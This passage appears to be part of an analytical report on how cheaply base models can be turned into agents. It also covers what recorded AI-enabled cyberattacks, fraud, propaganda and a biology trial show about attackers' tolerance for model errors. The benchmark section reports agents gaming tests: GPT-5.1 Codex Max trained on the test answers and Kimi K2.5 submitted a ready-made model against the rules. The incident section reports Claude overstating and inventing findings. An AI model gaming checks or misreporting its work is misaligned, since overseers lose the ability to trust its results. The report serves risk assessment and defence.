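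The 89% may be too high. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained models on the test's answers, because the file labelled as training data contained the test. Rank and colleagues gave such runs the untrained model's score, but they relied on another language model to catch them, and it may have missed some. Later results make this less of a worry. *AutoTrainess* (2026), like *TrainExplorer*, produced models that averaged over 90% on this test. It gives an agent fixed procedures for preparing data, training and testing, and reached 96.8% with GPT-5.4.

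The developers were also trying to make general-purpose models, while each agent only had to raise one score. This makes the comparison an unfair test of engineering skill, but a person who wants a model for one harmful task may not care whether it can do anything else.

A more serious limitation is that the test covers only a single call. If a model gets each call right 92% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will complete 20 calls only 19% of the time. A real tool loop also requires the model to choose which function to use, read the results and notice when something has gone wrong. So ten hours of training can remove one of the most obvious faults of a base-model agent, but nobody tested these models on a long job afterwards.

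### A thousand examples of reasoning

The best-known evidence that a small amount of data can greatly change a model is *s1*, by Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025). They collected 59,029 difficult questions, mostly mathematical, and had a Google Gemini model write out its reasoning and answer for each. They then selected 1,000 examples for quality, difficulty and variety, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to imitate Gemini's reasoning and answers.

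The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours, which would cost around $20 at the rental prices that Rank and colleagues give. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and then to 56.7% when the software inserted the word "Wait" to stop the model from finishing too early. The total improvement was nine of the 30 problems. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, inserting "Wait" made an untrained base model much worse, so the trick may depend on the training. Scores also rose by 9 points on MATH500 and by 10.6 points on a set of graduate-level science questions.

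Choosing the examples well made a big difference. Training on 1,000 examples picked at random from the collection, after basic quality checks, gave 36.7% on AIME, while training on all 59,000 gave 53.3% and took 394 chip-hours. Only 53.6% of the answers in the chosen set were correct, which suggests the model was learning how to work through a problem rather than facts. Muennighoff and colleagues think the model already had the ability from pretraining and that their examples activated it.

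This result is weaker evidence about base models than it may seem, because Muennighoff and colleagues' starting model, which they call a base model, had already been through Alibaba's post-training. The $20 also leaves out the cost of collecting and filtering the examples, and whatever Google spent on the model that wrote them. Someone who downloads the published set avoids those costs, as the argument about a thousand examples would lead us to expect.

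Muennighoff and colleagues later got better results with s1.1, a version trained on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1 instead of Gemini. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes s1.1 models in several sizes. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) reports that the gains from training on long reasoning vary a lot with the starting model. Models with 3 billion parameters or fewer don't reliably benefit, and they do better with shorter examples. If the training mainly activates abilities a model already has, small models may benefit less because they have less ability to activate.

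### Rewards instead of examples

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a true base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, using outcome-based reinforcement learning and no examples. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the rewards came from simple rules. A program checked whether the answer was right, for example by running the code, and whether the model had put its reasoning between the required markers.

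R1-Zero kept improving throughout training. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), it began to reconsider its work and try other approaches without being shown how. However, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed languages. To fix this, DeepSeek built R1 by training first on thousands of conversational examples, then alternating between reinforcement learning and training on further examples, including a set of about 800,000.

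DeepSeek says it spent $294,000 training R1 (CTV News, *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*). That excludes the V3 base model, for which estimates range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million (The Decoder, *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*). R1-Zero seems to have accounted for about $203,000 of the $294,000, based on 198 hours of training on 512 chips at $2 per chip-hour (*China's AI Model Lands on Nature Cover!*, a web article). The web article's headline wrongly gives $2 million, but its numbers for the two training runs add up to roughly DeepSeek's total.

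R1-Zero therefore cost about ten thousand times as much to train as s1. Most individuals couldn't afford that, but many companies, governments and large criminal groups could. They would also need engineers to run the training and tasks that a program can grade. Later experiments on smaller base models suggest that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at producing solutions it could already sometimes find, so R1-Zero may have had less to learn than its improvement implies.

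### From reasoning to using tools

s1 and R1-Zero learned to solve problems with one final answer. An agent also has to act and respond to results it didn't write.

The most direct evidence on a true base model still comes from PaLM, whose smaller versions learned to use Wikipedia from 3,000 successful runs. *LIMI* (2025) reports that a model trained on 78 examples of programming and research work scored 73.5% on AgencyBench, a test of agents, and beat models trained on up to 128 times as much data. This result is weaker evidence about base models if the starting model could already do some agent work.

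*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) finds that a small, carefully chosen set of recorded runs can produce a good software agent, provided the model already understands code and tool use. Yandex's experience fits this. An early version of its model, which had seen no tool use in pretraining, did substantially worse on most agent tests than a 35-billion-parameter Qwen base model after both received the same training on agent examples.

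The best evidence on long jobs comes from Gao and colleagues, who trained a model to do the PostTrainBench job. They built 281 practice tasks, had stronger models attempt them for up to five hours each, and kept 324 sessions, discarding those in which the agent had picked up bad habits or hadn't improved the model it was training. Training Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the sessions they kept raised its PostTrainBench score from 13.1% to 30.0%, slightly above the 27.8% that GPT-5.5 achieved in the same set-up. Before the training, it completed at least one training run in 15 of the 28 jobs. Afterwards it did so in all 28.

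This is an impressive change for 324 recorded sessions, since the jobs last up to ten hours and involve a lot of debugging. But the practice tasks closely resembled the test, and the researchers had downloaded useful datasets in advance for every agent. Careful filtering was also essential. On a shorter version of the benchmark, the model scored 53.3% with both filters and at most 30.7% with only one. Most importantly, the starting model seems to have been post-trained already. Like s1, which did this for reasoning, the work shows that a small training set can make a chat model much better, in this case as an agent, but it doesn't test a base model directly.

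There is less evidence that an agent can be trained without examples, as R1-Zero was. *Tool-R0* (2026) trains models to call tools through self-play, with no supplied data, whereas one of the datasets in its comparison contains over 500,000 dialogues. But in *ImagineAgent* (2026), a model that interprets images used its tools less and less when trained directly with reinforcement learning, so its developers trained it on examples first. A model can only be rewarded for using a tool well if it uses the tool at all, so a base model that rarely produces a valid call could easily have the same problem.

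### Less skill required

PostTrainBench also shows that people can now have an AI agent train a model without knowing how to do it themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, raised the average score to only 9.9%. *TrainExplorer* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 36.2%.

Commercial agents like these run on their developers' servers, where the company can refuse a request or close an account. Open models used to be much worse at training other models. When GLM-4.7 did the training on its own, the trained models averaged 7.5%, no better than the untrained ones. The average rose to 33.4% when it used *ANDES* (2026), a tool that generates training data aimed at a model's weaknesses. Systems like *TrainExplorer* also help make it possible to have this work done by a model that no company monitors. Its developers acknowledge that making models easier to adapt could also help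 people optimise them for harmful purposes.

All of this concerns models with at most 4 billion parameters. *TrainExplorer* lists larger models and training across many machines as untested. A larger model needs more chips and can fail in more complicated ways.

### Who can get the weights

Several capable base models are available to download, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, the trillion-parameter base version of Kimi K2, Yandex's 80-billion-parameter model, Olmo 3, and smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families. None is close to the strongest models of late 2026. Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of any Claude model, and OpenAI and Google withhold those of their leading models.

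Some developers publish only the post-trained version of a model. OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models in 2025, and Alibaba did it with the largest Qwen3 models while releasing base versions of the smaller ones. Withholding the base version probably does little to prevent misuse, because the post-trained one is already a better agent. During one PostTrainBench run, Kimi K2.5 failed repeatedly to train Qwen3-1.7B and then submitted Alibaba's own chat version instead. This broke the benchmark's rules, but a misuser would be free to use the chat version.

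The main attraction of a base model for someone who wants to misuse it is that nobody has trained it to refuse. Training it only to use tools wouldn't necessarily make it start refusing. Base weights therefore matter most when the post-trained version refuses the work or the developer hasn't released one.

### An interface compared with a download

A developer can also let people use a base model without giving them its weights. The user sends text to the developer's servers and gets a continuation back. This access is enough for many of the methods earlier experiments tried, including worked examples, a tool loop and repeated attempts. METR's test of gpt-4-base, whose weights OpenAI has never published, needed only this kind of access.

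| | Monitored interface | Public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, scaffolds and retries | Possible within the provider's limits and at its prices | Limited only by the user's hardware |
| The model's own probabilities | Available if the provider shares them | Always available |
| Further training | Possible only if the provider offers it, and the provider can inspect the data | Possible in private |
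| Oversight | The provider can keep records and look for misuse | Nobody else need know |
| Ending access | The provider can close an account or withdraw the model | Nobody can recall the copies |

When users reach a model through a provider's interface, its unreliability can make monitoring easier. In the spreadsheet example, rerunning the whole job until one sheet came out right took tens of thousands of calls, and a provider might well notice that much traffic. But checking and undoing each step took fewer than 30 calls, which would look ordinary.

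A strong model behind an interface can also help someone improve a weaker model whose weights they already have. Muennighoff and colleagues obtained all their reasoning examples through Google's interface to Gemini. Providers can make this harder by hiding a model's reasoning, but that may not be enough for agents. Gao and colleagues left the reasoning summaries out of their recorded sessions, and their model still learned a great deal from the rest.

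Published weights also become easier to improve over time. DeepSeek-V3-Base hasn't changed since its release, but anyone who downloads it now can get training examples and automated help that didn't exist then. A company running the same model behind an interface could respond by tightening its limits or shutting the model down.

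## What recorded misuse shows about tolerance for failure

Retries only help people who can tolerate failure, and tests on harmless tasks can't measure the consequences of failure for someone committing a crime. The best evidence of those consequences comes from AI developers and security teams that have caught people misusing AI.

In recorded cases of misuse, people put up with a lot of errors. They checked the model's work or moved on to another target, and often got at least part of what they wanted. Errors mattered more when a target was well defended, and probably also in laboratory work, where an attempt can take days. As far as anyone knows, the models involved were all post-trained, so a base-model agent would presumably have failed more often.

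### Thirty targets and a handful of break-ins

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude to break into organisations and steal information. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the group as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

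Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. The operators chose the targets and stepped in at a few important points to decide when to go from studying a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen login details to get further in, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented them. It claimed to have login details that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic says the operators had to check every result carefully, and considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But ten minutes is a short time to check hours of work, and many of the false claims were probably easy to expose, since the operators could test login details by trying to log in.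 Anthropic doesn't say how many errors the operators missed, or whether any of them caused a break-in to fail.

The group could tolerate failures partly because it had so many targets. If "a handful" means five, each attack had about a 17% chance of success. An attacker who needed to get into one particular organisation would face those odds, but one who would accept any of the 30 would have a 99.6% chance of getting into at least one, if the outcomes were independent. This is the same calculation as pass@k, with targets in place of attempts.

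An alarm at one organisation also may not stop the attack on the next unless somebody connects the two. Anthropic could do so in this case because all the work went through its servers. It eventually detected the group because of the sustained activity and closed the group's accounts.

### Moving on after a failure

The fullest record of an attacker's failures is in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), published by Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS. In January and February 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group used at least two commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. In several cases the attacker then took over much of the victim organisation's network, possibly to prepare for demanding a ransom.

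AWS rated the attacker's own skills as low to medium and found that almost everything the attacker tried beyond the simplest automated attacks failed. The AI services gave technically accurate instructions, but the attacker couldn't adapt them when a network differed from the plan. The AI-written tools also broke in unusual conditions. When a target was well defended, the attacker gave up and looked for an easier one.

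Models without agent training recover poorly from mistakes, and in this case the attacker couldn't compensate for that weakness. It hardly mattered as long as there were plenty of badly protected devices left to try. AWS doesn't say how many devices the attacker tried, so the success rate could have been very low.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and gives the number of targets for several of them. The table compares three of those cases with the 2025 campaign.

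| Campaign | Known targets | Known successes |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored espionage, 2025 | About 30 | A handful |
| Lone activist attacking political organisations in Europe | 42 | At least 14 |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group | About 50 | At least 3 |
| Criminal seeking access to an unreleased Claude model | About 30 AI companies | Main goal never reached |

The activist got into a third of the known targets and stole party members' records and a mailbox of 15,000 messages. Anthropic says a campaign like this would have needed many skilled people just a year earlier.

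The criminal in the last row attacked about 30 companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways of reaching the unreleased model, all of which failed. Having many targets didn't help because the criminal wanted one particular thing, which its owner was guarding. The criminal did profit from other parts of the operation, including access to AI services that victims were paying for.

Detection can also delay attackers less than it used to. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose agents automatically reworked the group's software whenever security products recognised it. The group could recover quickly, but only because its agents programmed well enough to make the repairs. A less reliable agent might not allow such a quick recovery.

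The 2026 cases give some support to the view that a person can provide whatever coherence serious harm requires. Anthropic reports that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins. Automation made attacks cheaper and allowed more of them at once, but it didn't determine how severe each one was.

### Failing in private

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Agents were already the normal choice, as 80% of these users had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Most used the model to prepare for attacks. About 69% used it to help develop tools such as malicious software, but only 6.5% used it to move through a network after breaking in.

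One would expect this if attackers prefer to use an unreliable model where its mistakes don't harm them. An attacker can fix a faulty program and run it again on their own computer, but a mistake inside someone else's network might set off an alarm. Other possible reasons are that many attackers never get inside a network and that those who do may already have good tools for the job.

Guru and colleagues rated 33% of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second. Better detection may explain some of the rise. The rating measures how worrying the use of AI was, not whether an attack succeeded, so the rise doesn't show that AI-assisted attacks were failing less often.

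The Chinese-speaking espionage group did much of its preparation on its own test systems, where its agents could fail repeatedly without any victim noticing. Anthropic says one line of this work still turned up more than a dozen possible new security flaws in a month.

Work that succeeds in private can still go wrong later. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who used AI to find an unknown flaw in popular software and write a program to exploit it. They planned to use the program on many victims, but Google discovered it and alerted the software's maker, possibly before the attack began. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the criminals had also made implementation errors that probably interfered with its use. It isn't clear whether the errors alone would have stopped them.

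The program also contained an invented severity score for the flaw. This didn't affect how the program worked, but it was one of the signs that convinced Google an AI model had helped write it. An error like this can help investigators even if it doesn't protect the victims.

### Fraud, propaganda and surveillance

Some misuse involves no break-in. In April 2026, a Chinese app company was running more than 20 dating apps on which most of the profiles were Claude playing a character. Anthropic counted over 4,700 characters, who exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Users thought they were talking to real people, and had to pay to keep talking after their free messages ran out. The company hired real people for video calls and other tasks Claude couldn't do.

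If one of the characters said something strange, the company risked losing one customer out of thousands. Its software kept track of which users had become suspicious. But Claude stayed in character in nearly all the conversations Anthropic sampled, so the case doesn't show how well the fraud would have worked with a model that often lost track of the conversation. Anthropic also doesn't say how much money the users lost.

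The propaganda cases show that producing more material doesn't necessarily achieve anything. One advertising company used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and hardly any real readers seem to have responded. Most of the propaganda that Anthropic found drew little or no genuine attention. The exceptions mostly went out through state media that already had an audience. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that propagandists had achieved no breakthrough with Google's Gemini models, and it hadn't seen the resulting material in circulation.

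These propagandists' main problem was finding readers, so a better model might not have helped them, and an unreliable one might not have hurt them much. Continuing a news article is also close to what a base model learns in training, and an operator can discard bad articles.

Surveillance may tolerate errors because a person wrongly labelled a dissident suffers for the mistake, while the officials responsible may never find out or care. Anthropic describes an Iranian unit that had Claude analyse hundreds of thousands of social media posts and then chose 39 opposition accounts to monitor. It also describes a Chinese office that used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month, work that had previously taken many teams of analysts. Anthropic doesn't report how accurate the AI's work was in either case.

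### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In laboratory work, by contrast, a failed attempt uses up time and materials. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helped 153 people with little or no laboratory experience perform tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, and the other half could use only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and could attempt each task as often as they liked.

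Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks at the core of the process, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but even this difference could have been chance. Combining the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes no benefit.

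The models' errors seem to have been part of the problem. In the DNA assembly task, they frequently suggested the wrong sequences and materials. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the other group, but was no better at requesting the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer.

A programmer can find out within seconds that a piece of code doesn't work. In this trial, participants who sent DNA for checking waited up to a day for the result, on top of the time it took to make the DNA. Being allowed unlimited attempts helps much less when there is only time for a few. The study also supplied the laboratory and materials, which someone working alone would have to find and replace.

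The trial is weak evidence that AI gives novices no help. So few participants completed the core tasks that even if AI had doubled the odds of completion, the study would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The trial also didn't test agents, since participants asked the AI questions and did the laboratory work by hand, and no model ran experiments or managed the project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the effect of models with better software and tools around them.

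Experts may lose less time to a model's errors because they can spot more of them. Anthropic describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for biological work that could also contribute to weapons. It doesn't claim that the researchers intended harm, and says the cases aren't evidence of an imminent threat. In one case, Anthropic's strongest safeguards had confined a researcher to older, weaker models. Anthropic judged that these models gave mainly clerical help, which is still useful to someone who already knows how to do the science.

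### What a failure costs in each kind of misuse

Four properties seem to explain most of the differences between these cases. The ratings in the table are judgements based on the cases and on how each kind of work is normally done, and nobody has measured them.

| Kind of misuse | Are attempts cheap? | Is success easy to recognise? | Can failures be undone? | Do failures alert defenders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
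| Fraud by message | Yes | Yes, the victim pays | Rarely with the same victim | Sometimes, if victims report it |
| Propaganda | Yes | No, influence is hard to measure | Mostly, by replacing posts and accounts | Sometimes, when many posts look alike |
| Picking out people for surveillance | Yes | No | By the operator, but often not for the person accused | Rarely |
| Writing attack software in private | Yes | Often, by testing it | Yes | No, unless the model's provider notices |
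| Breaking into any of many targets | Yes | Yes | Rarely, but there are other targets | Sometimes |
| Breaking into one well-defended target | Usually not | Usually | Rarely | Often |
| Laboratory work | No | Only after slow tests | No, the materials are gone | Rarely |

Unreliability is least of an obstacle when someone writes software in private, because they can usually catch mistakes and undo them. It is more of an obstacle when someone tries to break into one well-defended target, where some mistakes may end the attempt for good.

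The effect of each property depends on the others. A propagandist can produce articles cheaply but will struggle to improve them without knowing which ones change anybody's mind. A surveillance office also has trouble recognising success, but this protects nobody if the office doesn't mind being wrong.

Defenders can also change some of these properties. The well-protected networks that AWS describes made failure more likely and gave the attacker a reason to leave. Providers that watch for suspicious activity can make even private failures risky if the attacker uses their servers.

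### What incident reports leave out

Someone who gives up on a useless agent after an afternoon will probably never appear in an incident report. Anthropic says it selected its 2026 cases because they were notable or new, not because they were typical. Guru and colleagues included only accounts for which they had enough detail about what the user was doing. Both selections probably favour people who made some progress. AWS documented an unusual number of failures in its case, and could do so only because the attacker had left working notes on a publicly accessible server.

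The reports also omit undetected attacks, which may include some of the most successful. We therefore can't tell from the reports what share of attempts succeed, or whether the recorded cases make misuse look easier or harder than it is.

Reports of misuse also rarely show why an attack failed. The model may have made a mistake, the operator may have misused a correct answer, or the target may have been secure. None of these reports includes all three facts investigators would need to measure tolerance for failure properly: how many errors the model made, how many the operator caught, and what happened after those the operator missed.

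### Why base models don't appear in these cases

None of these cases is known to have involved a base model. Anthropic's cases involved Claude models, and the attacker in AWS's case used commercial services. Google didn't identify the model behind the criminals' program but doubts it was Gemini. The lack of known base-model cases has at least three possible explanations.

One reason is that misusers had better models available. This is probably the main reason in the cyber cases, since criminals go to considerable trouble to get the best models. Anthropic describes a trade in stolen access to them, including one group that advertised cheap Claude access, secretly supplied a different model and stole its customers' login details. Refusals don't necessarily drive people to base models either. One platform for biology researchers sent the requests that Claude refused to another developer's more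 permissive model. Anyone who wants to avoid a provider altogether can download a post-trained open model.

Another explanation is that base models don't work well enough. METR's test of gpt-4-base supports this, but the incident reports add little to that evidence. People who can get Claude have no reason to struggle with a base model, so their choice shows that Claude is better but doesn't show that a base model would have been useless to them.

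People may also have misused base models without anyone noticing. No provider sees what people do with downloaded weights, and investigators who find a fake article or a malicious program often can't tell which model wrote it. Google recognised AI authorship partly from the code's tidy, textbook style, which a base model imitating an ordinary programmer might not produce.

The lack of recorded cases is therefore weak evidence that incoherence protects anyone from misuse. It would be stronger evidence if misusers lost access to the better models and still didn't turn to base models, and if investigators could see what people run on their own machines.
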